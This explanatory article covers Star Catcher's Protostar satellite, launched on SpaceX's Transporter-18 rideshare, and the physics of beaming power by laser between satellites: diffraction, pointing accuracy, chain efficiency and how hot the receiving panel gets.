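# Protostar, the prototype laser power grid that SpaceX launched with space data centers in view

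## What did SpaceX launch, and what is the "laser grid"?

SpaceX launched Protostar, an experimental satellite, into orbit on October 1, 2026. Star Catcher Industries, a startup in Jacksonville, Florida, owns Protostar and wants to use it to send electric power by laser to a second, smaller satellite. Engineers call this power beaming, in which energy crosses space as light or radio waves and the receiver turns it back into electricity. If the method works, Star Catcher plans to launch a fleet of transmitting satellites and sell power to other operators' spacecraft. News reports call this planned fleet, the Star Catcher Network, the "laser grid."

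SpaceX launched the satellite, as it does for any customer who buys a place on the rocket, but the "laser grid" is Star Catcher's project. Two days before the launch, *SpaceX To Launch Prototype Laser Grid For AI Data Centers In Space* (Leong, 2026), an article on the technology site HotHardware, described a test in which Star Catcher would beam concentrated laser energy between two spacecraft in Earth orbit. The headline mentions only SpaceX, so readers could easily miss Star Catcher's role. The grid is meant to carry power, although its name may suggest a communications network because satellites already exchange data by laser.

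Protostar is also not yet a grid. An electric grid joins many suppliers to many users, while Protostar has one transmitter and one receiver, a cubesat (a small satellite built to a standard box size) that it carries up and releases. *This Satellite Could Be the First Step Toward a Power Grid* (Rabie, 2026) describes Protostar as a small-scale version of the satellites that Star Catcher wants to have working as a grid by the end of the decade. Those larger satellites, which the company calls power nodes, would gather sunlight through lenses, convert it to wavelengths that solar panels absorb well, and beam it to the panels a client satellite already has. *Star Catcher Industries* (Ahmad, October 2025) describes a plan for 200 small satellites.

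The AI data centers in the headline are one of several groups of customers that Star Catcher hopes to serve, and nothing about Protostar is specific to data centers. Rabie reports that the company's suggested uses for extra power include connecting satellites directly to mobile phones, Earth observation with AI on board, and quick maneuvering for military craft. Andrew Rush, the company's chief executive, added AI computing in orbit in a statement before the launch. When the company announced its first funding in 2024, it listed computing in orbit alongside telecommunications, remote sensing, human spaceflight and national security.

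### The launch and its passengers

SpaceX launched Protostar on a Falcon 9, the rocket it uses for most of its launches. According to NASA's *Transporter-18 SmallSats Encapsulation* (2026), the rocket left Vandenberg Space Force Base in California at 11:32 a.m. Pacific time on Thursday, October 1. The flight, Transporter-18, was a rideshare, meaning that many customers shared one rocket. The previous flight in the series carried 81 payloads in July, according to Spaceflight Now's *Fire detectors, military tech demos, 3D printers among SpaceX rideshare payloads* (2026).

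A young company would choose a shared ride because it costs far less than a whole rocket. Next Spaceflight, a site that tracks launches, lists shared rides from $350,000 for up to 50 kilograms, or $7,000 a kilogram if the customer uses the whole allowance, and an entire Falcon 9 at $74 million. Buying a place on such a flight makes Star Catcher a SpaceX customer, and doesn't imply that SpaceX is a partner in what the satellite does afterwards.

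Transporter-18 carried 130 payloads, all of which reached their planned orbits, according to sorae's *スペースX、ライドシェアミッション「Transporter-18」の打ち上げを実施 130のペイロードを軌道投入* (2026). The Japanese report dates the launch to October 2 because it was already past midnight in Japan. Protostar had not yet begun its own work. *Орбитальным дата-центрам готовят лазерную подзарядку из космоса* (Antipov, 2026), written the day after the launch, noted that Star Catcher would first bring the satellite into service before trying to transfer power.

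Three of the payloads concern power or computing in space: Protostar, a Google satellite called MVP, and Reason-1, from a company called Cowboy Space. Мискевич lists them in *SpaceX запустила спутники для космических дата-центров и энергосетей*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider that draws on reporting by the American news site Axios. Wall (2026), in *Watch SpaceX launch Google AI satellite, 129 other payloads to orbit today*, also reports that the Google prototype was on board, and Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX’s rideshare launch kicks off milestone mission for Starfish Space’s first Otter*, mentions Cowboy Space's first satellite.

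MVP is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four of Google's own AI chips to test whether they can run reliably in orbit. Reason-1 is closer to Protostar in purpose, but Cowboy Space built it to collect solar energy in space and send it down to Earth. Baiju Bhatt, the company's founder and chief executive, told Axios that such a system could supply places without power infrastructure. He compared it to SpaceX's satellite internet service, calling it a kind of "Starlink for energy," and also saw a military use in powering reconnaissance drones. Ahmad, whose report is part of a series on space-based solar power companies, puts Star Catcher in a category of its own because it beams energy only from one spacecraft to another.

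Protostar's power laser will target the cubesat it brought along. There is no plan for the laser to power the satellite with AI chips, although all three satellites launched together.

Cowboy Space has since moved toward computing. Bhatt had already told Axios that orbital data centers were another possible line of business. At the end of October, Wall (2026) reported in *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* that the company intends to build its own 86-meter rocket to launch a constellation of these data centers, with a first flight in late 2028.

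### How a satellite gets its power

All this happens in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. A satellite 550 kilometers up travels at about 7.6 kilometers a second and circles the planet in about 96 minutes, or fifteen times a day.

Almost every satellite in Earth orbit runs on solar power. Sunlight there delivers about 1,361 watts to each square meter facing the Sun, an intensity known as one sun. Good spacecraft solar cells turn roughly 30 percent of that into electricity, so a square meter of panel produces about 400 watts.

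On most orbits, a satellite passes through Earth's shadow on every lap, a period engineers call eclipse. At 550 kilometers, an eclipse lasts up to about 36 minutes of each 96-minute orbit. The solar panels produce no power during that time, so the satellite runs on batteries that the panels charged in sunlight.

A small example shows what this costs. Suppose a satellite draws a steady kilowatt. In 36 minutes of shadow it uses 0.6 kilowatt-hours from its battery. The panels then have 60 minutes of sun in which to run the satellite and also put that energy back, so they have to deliver

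1 kW × 96/60 = 1.6 kW,

which takes about four square meters of panel, and somewhat more once the battery's own losses come in. With no eclipse, two and a half square meters would do. The battery meanwhile charges and discharges more than 5,000 times a year. That wears it out, so designers install a good deal more capacity than one eclipse requires.

All of this equipment has mass, and the operator must choose it before launch. Astronauts have added solar panels to the International Space Station, but an ordinary satellite keeps the panels it launched with, and radiation slowly degrades them. A service that delivered power on request would let satellites rely less on the equipment they launched with. Antipov says that if it worked, designers could use some of the mass now taken up by power equipment for computers or sensors, and old satellites with worn panels might stay in use longer.

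Operators can already avoid most of the darkness by using a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and keeps the Sun off to one side of the satellite nearly all the time. This is a type of sun-synchronous orbit, in which a satellite crosses any given latitude at the same local solar time on every pass, in this case around sunrise or sunset. The orbit passes near the poles, and the extra pull of Earth's slight equatorial bulge slowly turns its plane. At the right tilt, the plane turns about one degree a day, which matches Earth's motion around the Sun. At 550 kilometers, a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit still passes through Earth's shadow, but only during one season each year, and these eclipses are shorter than usual.

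Next Spaceflight lists Transporter-18's destination as a sun-synchronous orbit. Such an orbit does not guarantee constant sunlight, since a satellite that crosses the equator near noon and midnight goes through a long eclipse every time it circles the Earth. SpaceX's rideshare program treats the dawn-dusk orbit as a separate destination; Spaceflight Now mentions a flight there called Twilight.

### Star Catcher and the claimed shortage

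Andrew Rush, Michael Snyder and Bryan Lyandvert founded Star Catcher in 2024. SatNews' *Star Catcher closes million$$ seed round* (2024), which reproduces much of the company's own account, describes their backgrounds. Rush ran Made In Space, which developed manufacturing in orbit, and sold it in 2020 to Redwire, a maker of space equipment, where he became president and chief operating officer. Snyder was chief engineer at Made In Space and chief technology officer at Redwire, the post he now holds at Star Catcher. Lyandvert worked at Amazon and then in venture investing. Rush's work at Redwire included new solar arrays for the space station, so he has firsthand experience with the conventional remedy for a power shortage.

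The three began with $12.25 million from investors. They planned ground tests and then a demonstration in orbit in late 2025. Protostar flew about a year later. By then the company had raised another $65 million, according to IET's *World's first power grid in space set to be reality*.

Star Catcher justifies its business by arguing that satellites are short of power. The company calls power supply "the fundamental limiting factor" for them, as quoted in heise online's *Star Catcher beams energy with record power*. In its 2024 announcement, it expected more than 40,000 satellites in low Earth orbit by 2030 and said they would need 840 megawatts of generating capacity, compared with the tens of megawatts in space at the time.

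The forecast, which comes from a company that hopes to sell the power, assumes large satellites that use a lot of power. Divided evenly among 40,000 satellites, 840 megawatts is 21 kilowatts each. At 400 watts per square meter, the average satellite would need more than 50 square meters of panel, about the floor area of a small apartment.

A more basic problem with using the 840 megawatts as a measure of the market is that it includes all the power those satellites would need. Nearly all of them will carry solar panels sized by their builders to meet that need, so a power company could sell only what the panels fail to cover. The announcement gives no estimate of that shortfall.

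The claim is right that power in orbit is expensive. A builder who wants more of it can fit bigger panels and heavier batteries, but these add launch mass, folding mechanisms, and drag from the thin upper atmosphere. Leong's further claim that solar wings are reaching their physical limit seems too strong as a general statement, because the space station's arrays produce far more than 21 kilowatts, and most satellite builders first run out of budget or room inside the rocket. If satellites could not make more power for themselves, Star Catcher might find buyers for beamed power at almost any price, but if they can, its service has to be cheaper or more convenient than another few square meters of panel.

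### What an orbital data center is

An orbital data center is a satellite or group of satellites carrying AI chips that compute in space. The chips run on solar power, and they receive requests and return answers by radio or laser link. No sizable one exists yet. Google's four-chip MVP is a test of components, and *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026) describes the program behind it as a "moonshot".

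Orbital data centers are attractive largely because of problems on the ground. *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026) describes growing opposition to data centers over their electricity use and, in many cases, the water that cools them. Data centers in orbit would have no neighbors to object, wouldn't have to wait for a grid connection, and could get nearly constant sunlight.

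How long a satellite spends in Earth's shadow depends on its orbit, and this matters more for a data center than for most satellites. A satellite that photographs the ground can put off much of its work until it is back in the sun, but AI chips are expensive and earn back their cost by running around the clock. With the same figures as before, a one-megawatt data center on an orbit with full eclipses would need about 4,000 square meters of panel and would drain 600 kilowatt-hours from its batteries on each pass through the shadow. On a dawn-dusk orbit, during the months without eclipses, the same data center would need about 2,500 square meters and would use its batteries almost not at all.

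## How does one satellite send power to another with a laser?

A power node is a small solar power station that turns its electricity into laser light. Lenses focus sunlight onto solar cells, the cells power lasers, and a telescope aims the laser beam at the client satellite's panels, which make electricity from it much as they do from sunlight. Every step loses energy, and most of the loss comes from turning sunlight into electricity and then back into light. Star Catcher has to accept that loss because sunlight, however strongly a lens concentrates it, spreads out too quickly to power a satellite hundreds of kilometers away.

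### From sunlight to a laser beam

The node collects sunlight with Fresnel lenses. An ordinary magnifying glass several meters across would be far too thick and heavy to launch. Only the slope of its surface bends the light, so a Fresnel lens keeps that slope and leaves out most of the glass. Northwestern University's *Power System* compares the lens to a dart board, with concentric rings of prisms that focus the light. The rings can be shallow enough to mold into a thin film.

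According to NASA, the engineer Mark O'Neill saw these lenses as a way to save on expensive solar cells, because a small cell under concentrated light makes as much electricity as a larger one in plain sunlight. NASA used his lens on Deep Space 1, a probe that needed electricity for its ion engine. Bending the lens into an arch also lets it focus well enough when it doesn't hold its exact shape, which would help with a lens array many meters wide that unfolds in orbit.

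Any concentrator has to point almost directly at the Sun. A flat solar panel tilted by ten degrees loses less than 2 percent of its light, but a lens tilted that far can focus the light completely off the cell. A power node therefore has to keep its lenses pointed at the Sun while its beam follows a client satellite in another direction.

Published descriptions disagree about what the node does with the concentrated light. Ahmad writes that it beams "broad-spectrum energy" to the client. Reim, in *Star Catcher Plans Orbital Power-Beaming Demo This Year*, describes a plan to redirect concentrated sunlight. The Journal of Space Commerce's *On-Orbit Precision Acquisition and Tracking Demonstrated by Star Catcher* (2026) describes "refining" sunlight into wavelengths that suit solar panels. Any of these could mean that the sunlight itself travels on to the client, but heise online and IET both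 describe a laser.

Star Catcher's planned nodes use lasers that run on solar electricity. The most detailed account, *Star Catcher* by Helena, an investor in the company, describes lenses that concentrate sunlight, which is converted into electricity to power laser cavities that emit three wavelengths at once. Helena's investment is more likely to bias its view of the business than its description of the hardware. *Star Catcher Industries Reports Wireless Power Beaming Record* (2025) is consistent with this account, as it describes ground tests with lasers at several wavelengths. The term "refined sunlight" is imprecise, because the node's solar cells absorb the sunlight and the lasers produce new light.

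A laser cavity is a space between two mirrors that contains a material energized by electricity. Light bouncing between the mirrors makes the material give off more light of the same wavelength, in step and in the same direction. One mirror lets part of the light through as the beam.

The three wavelengths match the three layers of a triple-junction cell. The layers are wired in series, so a layer that receives no suitable light limits the current from the other two. Simpler cells need only one wavelength. *PaddleSat Optical Charging Station in Space* (Nair, O'Connell and colleagues, 2025) uses 980 nanometers, in the near infrared just beyond red light. Silicon cells respond well to that wavelength, and manufacturers already sell powerful, efficient laser diodes for it.

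### Why the node can't just redirect sunlight

Seen from Earth orbit, the Sun is a disk about half a degree (0.0093 radians) wide, so light from its left and right edges reaches a lens from slightly different directions. The lens can bend both, but it can't make them parallel to each other, so the light spreads by 9.3 meters for every kilometer it travels.

Take a collector 20 meters square, with an area of 400 square meters, and suppose that it sends every bit of its sunlight toward a client 1,000 kilometers away:

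Sunlight collected: 1,361 W/m² × 400 m² = 544 kW

Width of the lit patch: 0.0093 × 1,000 km = 9.3 km

Area of the patch: about 68 million m²

Intensity at the client: 544,000 W / 68,000,000 m² = 0.008 W/m²

That is about six millionths of the intensity of full sunlight. A client satellite with ten square meters of solar panel would generate roughly 0.02 watts, enough for a dim indicator light.

Concentrating the sunlight more strongly before sending it out would not help, because optics can squeeze light into a smaller area only by making it spread over a wider angle, which cancels the gain at a distance. Filtering out the wavelengths that solar cells use poorly would not help either, because each remaining color would still spread by half a degree.

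Another way to understand the limit is to picture the collector as seen from the client. At best, its whole surface looks as bright as the Sun's. But at 1,000 kilometers, a 20-meter collector looks hundreds of times narrower than the Sun, so it delivers very little light. It would look as large as the Sun from about 2.4 kilometers away, and beyond that distance it can't deliver light as intense as direct sunlight.

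The spread of sunlight hardly matters over short distances. In March 2025, Star Catcher sent concentrated solar energy over 100 meters in a football stadium, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Power Beaming Technology Demonstrated by Star Catcher*. Sunlight spreads by less than a meter at that range, but the same method could not work between satellites hundreds of kilometers apart.

### How wide the laser's spot becomes

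Laser light can leave a telescope almost perfectly parallel, but it still spreads a little. Any wave that passes through an opening spreads out afterwards, an effect called diffraction. The narrower the opening and the longer the wavelength, the faster it spreads. For a round opening, the smallest possible spot is

spot diameter = 2.44 × wavelength × distance / transmitter aperture,

where the aperture is the width of the lens or mirror that sends the beam. At a wavelength of 850 nanometers, the formula gives these spot diameters:

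| Transmitter aperture | At 100 km | At 500 km | At 1,000 km | At 2,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2.1 m | 10 m | 21 m | 41 m |
| 50 cm | 0.4 m | 2.1 m | 4.1 m | 8.3 m |
| 1 m | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 2.1 m | 4.1 m |

A beam has no sharp edge, so its width depends on where the edge is defined. The factor of 2.44 places the edge at the first dark ring around the bright center, which encloses about 84 percent of the light. In *Phased-Array Laser Power Beaming from Cislunar Space to the Lunar Surface*, Turyshev (2025) instead assumes a beam that fades smoothly from the center and places the edge where the intensity has fallen to about 14 percent of its peak, which makes the spot about half as wide.

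Real beams are also wider than the ideal. Turyshev suggests that flight hardware with basic stabilization would spread its beam 1.3 to 2 times as much as a perfect laser, and that a transmitter that unfolds in orbit could do worse without good correction. According to Helena, the power nodes would use deformable mirrors. Slight changes in the shape of these mirrors can correct distortions in the beam, such as those caused by sunlight heating one side of the telescope.

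At short range, the formula holds only if the telescope focuses the beam on the receiver. Without focusing, the beam would arrive at least as wide as the transmitter. For a transmitter 15 centimeters wide, Nair and colleagues calculate an ideal spot of 0.8 centimeters at 500 meters, but they plan for about 10 centimeters to allow for imperfect optics and satellite vibration.

The formula also shows why Star Catcher uses light instead of radio waves. Microwaves for power beaming typically have a wavelength of about 5 centimeters, some 60,000 times longer than the laser's. A microwave beam sent from a 1-meter aperture would make a spot more than 120 kilometers wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometers.

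Once the spot is wider than the client's panel, the light that falls outside the panel is lost. With perfect aim, a 1-meter transmitter 1,000 kilometers away puts more than 80 percent of its laser light on a panel 2 meters square. A 10-centimeter transmitter puts only about 4 percent on the same panel, and the rest passes by into space or toward Earth.

Spreading a beam over a wider spot also makes it dimmer. An ideal beam of about 1.25 kilowatts from the 1-meter transmitter would reach an intensity of one sun at the center of its spot. The 10-centimeter transmitter would need 125 kilowatts to match that, because an aperture ten times narrower spreads the light over a hundred times the area. A more powerful laser can make up for small optics, but nearly all the additional light would miss the receiver.

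### Finding the client and staying on it

Engineers measure pointing errors in microradians, or millionths of a radian. An error of one microradian moves the beam by 1 meter at a distance of 1,000 kilometers. At that distance, a beam with a spot 2 meters wide would miss a small panel almost completely if its aim were off by two or three microradians.

Aiming a laser is much easier over short distances. Nair and colleagues propose a small companion satellite that would fly 100 to 500 meters from the satellite it charges. They expect it to aim its laser to within 20 microradians, which is an error of 1 centimeter at 500 meters. The same angle would produce an error of 20 meters at 1,000 kilometers.

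The transmitter also has to aim ahead of its target, because light takes time to travel. Light from a client 1,000 kilometers away takes 3.3 milliseconds to reach the transmitter, and the beam takes another 3.3 milliseconds to travel back. If the client is moving sideways at 7 kilometers a second relative to the transmitter, it covers about 47 meters in those 6.7 milliseconds, so a beam aimed at where the client appears to be would miss by that distance.

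This lead angle is twice the sideways speed divided by the speed of light, regardless of distance. At 7 kilometers a second, it is 47 microradians. The transmitter must therefore track the receiver in one direction and fire the laser in a slightly different one, and the angle between them changes as the satellites pass each other.

A sideways speed of 7 kilometers a second is typical of satellites whose orbits cross at a steep angle. If a node 1,500 kilometers up passes directly over a client at 550 kilometers and both are traveling the same way, their speeds differ by only about half a kilometer a second. The lead is then about 3 meters, and a beam aimed without it would still miss. Protostar's cubesat will drift away slowly after release, so it will need almost no lead.

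The node has to find a client before it can hold the beam on it. Ahmad reports that the client would supply its orbital elements, the numbers that describe its orbit, and would need no beacon or other added equipment. The node can use these elements to predict where the client will be, but such predictions are rarely accurate to within a meter or two. Nair and colleagues expect satellite navigation and radio ranging to locate a nearby satellite to within 1 to 10 meters, and they use cameras and optical beacons to locate it to within less than 1 meter.

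Without a beacon, the node would probably have to track light reflected from the client. That could be sunlight, but in eclipse the node would have to shine its own laser on the client and detect a faint reflection. Star Catcher's published descriptions don't include this step. The company's orbital software test in late 2025, Sextant Alpha, used data sent by two spacecraft to control which way a spacecraft pointed, according to The Journal of Space Commerce.

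Turyshev's design for the Moon does use a beacon, which the receiver sends out at 1 to 10 watts. A camera on the spacecraft, covering half a degree to either side, finds the beacon, and the spacecraft turns roughly toward it. A second sensor with a much narrower view then measures the beacon's position at least 1,000 times a second.

Vibration makes tracking harder. Satellites turn by speeding up or slowing down heavy spinning wheels, which shake the structure slightly. In Turyshev's model, the shaking is strongest between 40 and 120 cycles a second, too fast for the satellite to cancel by turning its whole body. Instead, a small, light mirror in the beam's path, called a fast-steering mirror, tilts to cancel vibrations of up to about 100 cycles a second, while the spacecraft's main pointing system corrects slower drifts.

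Turyshev calculates that, with both systems working, a vibration of about 0.1 microradians would remain, or 10 centimeters at 1,000 kilometers. In his simulations, the total pointing error, which also includes delays and imperfect knowledge of the orbit, stays within about 1 microradian. These results come from a model with assumed equipment, so they suggest that the required accuracy is possible, but a young company would still have to build a satellite that achieved it.

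Turyshev also provides a formula for how vibration reduces the light that a round receiver catches:

captured share = 1 − exp(−2r²/w²), with w² = (beam radius)² + (2 × jitter × distance)².

Here *r* is the receiver's radius, *w* is the effective radius of the trembling beam, and jitter is the typical size of the tremor in radians. With a half-meter transmitter and a 1-square-meter receiver 200 kilometers away, the receiver catches 90 percent of the light if the jitter stays within about 1 microradian, and 99 percent if it stays within about 0.3 microradians.

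Moving the same receiver to 1,000 kilometers, with the jitter still at 1 microradian, reduces the captured share from 90 percent to about 9 percent, because the beam is five times wider and the jitter moves it five times as far. A node could still serve distant clients by using a bigger mirror to make the spot smaller, but it would also need steadier pointing to benefit from the smaller spot.

Antipov thinks the main difficulty is keeping the beam on a small moving target, ahead of the laser itself. He notes that satellites with laser links already use similar pointing systems, but that pointing errors matter more when the beam carries power. A client buying electricity needs most of the light sent to it, while a communications receiver can work with a tiny fraction.

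Even a perfectly aimed beam produces less power if it strikes the panel at an angle. At 60 degrees from head-on, the panel catches half as much light per square meter, and a beam from behind produces no power on an ordinary one-sided panel. In sunlight, a client normally keeps its panels facing the Sun, so it would gain most from a node in roughly the same direction. It could turn its panels toward a node elsewhere, but it would give up some sunlight. In eclipse, it could turn them toward the node without losing any sunlight.

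### How much of the energy arrives

The efficiency of the whole chain is the product of the efficiencies of its steps. As an illustration, suppose that the node's solar cells convert 30 percent of the sunlight into electricity, the lasers turn 50 percent of that electricity into light, 80 percent of the light lands on the client's panel, and the panel converts half of what it catches:

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6 percent.

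A solar panel on the client, facing the Sun directly, would convert about 30 percent of the sunlight into electricity, five times as much as the laser link does. The table shows the power at each stage of the link when the client receives 1 kilowatt of electricity.

| Stage | Share passed on | Power remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the node's cells | | 16.7 kW |
| Electricity from the node's cells | 30% | 5.0 kW |
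| Laser light | 50% | 2.5 kW |
| Laser light on the client's panel | 80% | 2.0 kW |
| Electricity from the client's panel | 50% | 1.0 kW |

The node needs at least 12 square meters of collector to deliver that kilowatt. The client could make the same kilowatt in sunlight with about 2.5 square meters of extra panel. The node's lasers also produce 2.5 kilowatts of heat, which the node has to radiate away because there is no air to cool it.

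Some of these assumptions are generous for equipment in orbit. According to Turyshev, good space solar cells convert 28 to 33 percent of sunlight into electricity, and complete laser systems turn 30 to 40 percent of their electricity into light. Lasers have passed 50 percent only in the laboratory. He considers 40 to 44 percent realistic for cells designed to receive infrared laser light. If 80 percent of the beam still lands on the panel, the whole chain would be roughly 3 to 5 percent efficient.

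Converting light to electricity at the receiver is the one step where a laser does better than sunlight. A solar cell absorbs light in packets called photons, and each photon needs a minimum energy to release an electron. Sunlight contains many photons with too little energy, which a simple cell can't use, and many with more than enough, whose surplus becomes heat. An operator can choose a laser whose photons carry just over the minimum, so the cell wastes less energy.

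Some energy still becomes heat. *Laser power transmission in space* (2026) reports that the best recent laser receivers are about 65 percent efficient, and attributes the limit partly to electrical heating and partly to electrons that give their energy back as light. Those receivers are specialized, whereas Star Catcher plans to use panels built for sunlight. The 50 percent in the illustrative chain is an optimistic assumption for such panels. Using a 65 percent receiver instead would raise the chain's total efficiency from 6 to about 8 percent.

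Efficiency claims for power beaming can be misleading because the result depends on where the measurement starts. In the example above, the client's panel is 50 percent efficient. The efficiency is 40 percent measured from the laser light leaving the node, 20 percent measured from the node's electricity, and 6 percent measured from the sunlight.

Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this problem throughout the research they reviewed in *Wireless Energy Transfer for Space Applications*. They propose common measuring points along the chain, numbered R0 to R7, so that engineers can compare results taken at the same point. They also found that evidence for long-range transfer between spacecraft still comes mainly from models and simulations. One of the few results from orbit comes from a 2023 US Navy experiment on the International Space Station, for which Antipov reports an overall efficiency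 of about 11 percent over 1.45 meters.

### When the loss may be worth it

A client in full sunlight with room for more panels would usually do better to make its own power. According to Lin and colleagues, wireless transfer is most useful when a mission can't produce energy where or when it needs it. They don't see it as a general replacement for a spacecraft's own panels and batteries.

Laser power is most obviously useful to a satellite in eclipse, where even 6 percent of a node's sunlight would be a gain. Another startup, Mantis, has built its plans around this use. Optics & Photonics News' *startup aims to beam laser power to satellites in eclipse* describes a network of satellites in near-constant sunlight that would send power to customers passing through Earth's shadow.

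A satellite in eclipse can run on a lithium-ion battery instead of beamed power, and the battery returns around 90 percent of the energy put into it. Beamed power makes sense in eclipse only if avoiding the battery's weight and wear justifies using several times as much energy.

Nair and colleagues proposed a companion satellite that would fly so close to its host that both would enter Earth's shadow within a tenth of a second of each other. The companion would need a large battery to send power during the eclipse, and most of that battery's energy would be lost on the way to the host. It could still help an aging satellite whose battery was failing, because an operator could launch the companion years after the host.

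A node farther away may still be in sunlight when its client is in the dark, but often both will be in the dark. Star Catcher plans to put its nodes about 1,500 kilometers up and serve clients within 2,000 kilometers, according to Ahmad. A client at 550 kilometers that passes through the middle of Earth's shadow spends 36 minutes in eclipse. For about 21 of those minutes, every point at the nodes' altitude within 2,000 kilometers of the client is also in shadow, so nodes within range could send power only if they had stored it or received it from elsewhere.

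Star Catcher proposes a set of relay satellites that would never pass through Earth's shadow. Helena places them at an altitude of 10,000 kilometers, but to avoid the shadow they would also need orbits tilted well away from the direction of the Sun. Even television satellites at 36,000 kilometers go through eclipses around the equinoxes.

A relay adds a second laser transmission. With the same illustrative efficiencies, 6 percent of the relay's sunlight would become electricity at the node, and a fifth of that would become electricity at the client, or 1.2 percent of the original sunlight. The relay would also be at least 8,500 kilometers from the node. At that distance, the beam from a 1-meter transmitter would make a spot about 18 meters wide, roughly as wide as the node's lens array.

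Batteries compete less well with laser power on the Moon, because a night there lasts about two weeks and some craters near the poles never get sunlight. Turyshev finds that laser power could compete there on mass, particularly when several users share one transmitter and each needs power only part of the time. He expects a small nuclear reactor to be better for supplying a fixed base with several kilowatts of constant power.

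Sharing could also make beamed power worthwhile for satellites in sunlight. Without beamed power, a radar satellite that needs 5 extra kilowatts for ten minutes a day would have to carry bigger panels or batteries all the time. A node could supply that power and serve other clients for the rest of the day. The owner of an older satellite with worn panels might also pay a high price for power that kept it working. Customers would also compare beamed power with launching more satellites, as New Space Economy (2026) points out. A client that needs power around the clock would gain the least from sharing, because it would tie up the node's laser nearly all the time.

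## Can ordinary solar panels take ten times their usual power?

An ordinary satellite panel could probably make about twice its sunlit power from laser light without overheating. It could not make ten times that power for more than a minute or so, because the cells turn much of the beam into heat, and a panel in space can lose heat only by radiating it.

Star Catcher promises more, offering client satellites "two to ten times more power, on-demand, with no retrofit required" in its 2025 press release *Record-Breaking Optical Power Beaming Proves Path to Scalable Power Grid for Space*. When the company first raised funding, the range was five to ten times, according to IET's *First space-based energy grid could power satellites in low Earth orbit*. Rush repeated the upper figure in August 2026 in an interview for Engine's *#StartupsEverywhere* series. He said that most satellites in low Earth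 orbit have around 1,500 watts available, so a tenfold increase would give a typical client 15 kilowatts.

### What a solar cell does with laser light

A material's band gap is the minimum energy a photon needs to release an electron in it. Gallium arsenide, a common material for space cells, has a band gap of 1.42 electronvolts (eV). A photon's energy in eV is 1.24 divided by its wavelength in micrometers, so gallium arsenide responds to light up to about 870 nanometers and hardly at all beyond that. The best laser for such a cell has a wavelength just below this limit. Landis (1991), in *Photovoltaic Receivers for Laser Beamed Power in Space*, a report for NASA, puts the best wavelength at about 850 nanometers for gallium arsenide and about 950 for silicon.

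Landis's figures for one of the best gallium arsenide cells of the time show where the energy goes. A photon at 850 nanometers carries 1.46 eV. About 85 of every 100 such photons deliver an electron to the circuit, and each electron arrives at roughly 0.9 volts:

0.85 × 0.9 / 1.46 = 0.52, or 52 percent.

The same cell converted 21.7 percent of sunlight, so laser light of equal intensity would yield 2.4 times as much electricity and less heat. Landis calculates that the efficiency of one of the best silicon cells would rise from 24 percent in sunlight to 42 percent in laser light. Specialized laser receivers are even more efficient. The one in Fraunhofer ISE's *Record Efficiency of 68.9% for GaAs Thin Film Photovoltaic Cell* is very thin and has a mirror on its back.

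A triple-junction cell would gain less from laser light because its three layers already divide sunlight among themselves and waste less of it. AZUR SPACE, a German manufacturer, rates the efficiency of its standard triple-junction space cell at about 30 percent in sunlight. Even if laser light raised that to 50 percent, the cell would produce only 1.7 times as much power at the same intensity. A tenfold increase would therefore also require a beam about six times as intense as sunlight.

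### Why a triple-junction cell needs three colors

*Advances in multijunction solar cells* (2024) lists triple-junction cells among the most common types in space. The top layer, of indium gallium phosphide, absorbs visible light up to red. The middle layer, of gallium arsenide or a similar compound, absorbs near-infrared light, and the bottom layer, of germanium, absorbs longer infrared wavelengths. The layers are connected in series, so the one that releases the fewest electrons limits the current through the whole cell.

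A single infrared laser therefore works badly. Light at 980 nanometers, the wavelength Nair and colleagues chose for their charging satellite, would pass through the top two layers and be absorbed only by the germanium. Because the upper layers would generate no current, the cell would produce almost no power, however strong the beam.

Researchers at the Chiba Institute of Technology in Japan tried the three-color approach in *Conversion Efficiency of 45.0% in InGaP/InGaAs/Ge Triple-Junction Solar Cells* (2024). They lit a commercial cell about 7 millimeters wide with lasers at 635, 850 and 1,550 nanometers, one for each layer. Equal currents require equal numbers of electrons, and a red photon carries more than twice the energy of one at 1,550 nanometers, so the red laser has to supply the most power. The team calculated from each layer's response that the laser powers should be in the ratio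 2.0 : 1.4 : 1.0. The best result came at 2.8 : 1.5 : 1.0, because some of the red light leaked through the top layer into the middle one, and some of the 850-nanometer light into the germanium.

With that mixture, the cell converted 45.0 percent of the laser light into electricity, compared with 33.1 percent of simulated ground-level sunlight. The beam was about 13 times as intense as sunlight in orbit, and the cell produced about 18 times as much power as it had in the simulated sunlight. A triple-junction cell can therefore produce well over ten times its usual power. But this was a concentrator cell, built with thick metal contacts to carry strong currents, and a water-cooled copper block held it at 23 °C.

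Balancing the colors would be harder in orbit. Heat narrows the band gaps, which changes how much of each color the layers absorb, and the Chiba researchers had not yet tested their cell at high temperatures. Landis adds that radiation most reduces a cell's response at long wavelengths, where laser conversion is most efficient. The Chiba team could adjust three lasers while watching the cell's output. A power node would have to get that output data from its client, or work from a good model of each client's panel and accept some loss.

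Clients also use different cells. In The Space Show (2026), an interview program, Rush said that Star Catcher's beams combine visible and near-infrared wavelengths, and that silicon and gallium arsenide cells have different requirements. This mix is the right general approach to matching layers, but Star Catcher has not published its wavelengths or the efficiency its client panels reach.

### How hot the panel gets

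A panel settles at the temperature at which it radiates heat as fast as it takes it in. For a flat panel that radiates from both faces,

heat per square meter = 2 × 0.85 × 5.67×10⁻⁸ × T⁴,

where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The factor 0.85 is the emissivity, the panel's radiation as a share of what a perfect radiator would give off.

In full sunlight, a 30 percent efficient panel turns 408 of the 1,361 watts on each square meter into electricity. The other 953 watts become heat, and the panel settles at 315 K, or 42 °C. If a laser drives the panel to twice its sunlit output during an eclipse, and the panel converts the laser light at 50 percent efficiency, each square meter makes 817 watts of electricity and 817 watts of heat. That is less heat than in sunlight, so the panel runs cooler, at 303 K, or 30 °C.

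At ten times the sunlit output, each square meter of panel has to shed 4,083 watts, and its temperature reaches 454 K, or about 180 °C. That is just below the melting point of ordinary tin-lead solder, 183 °C.

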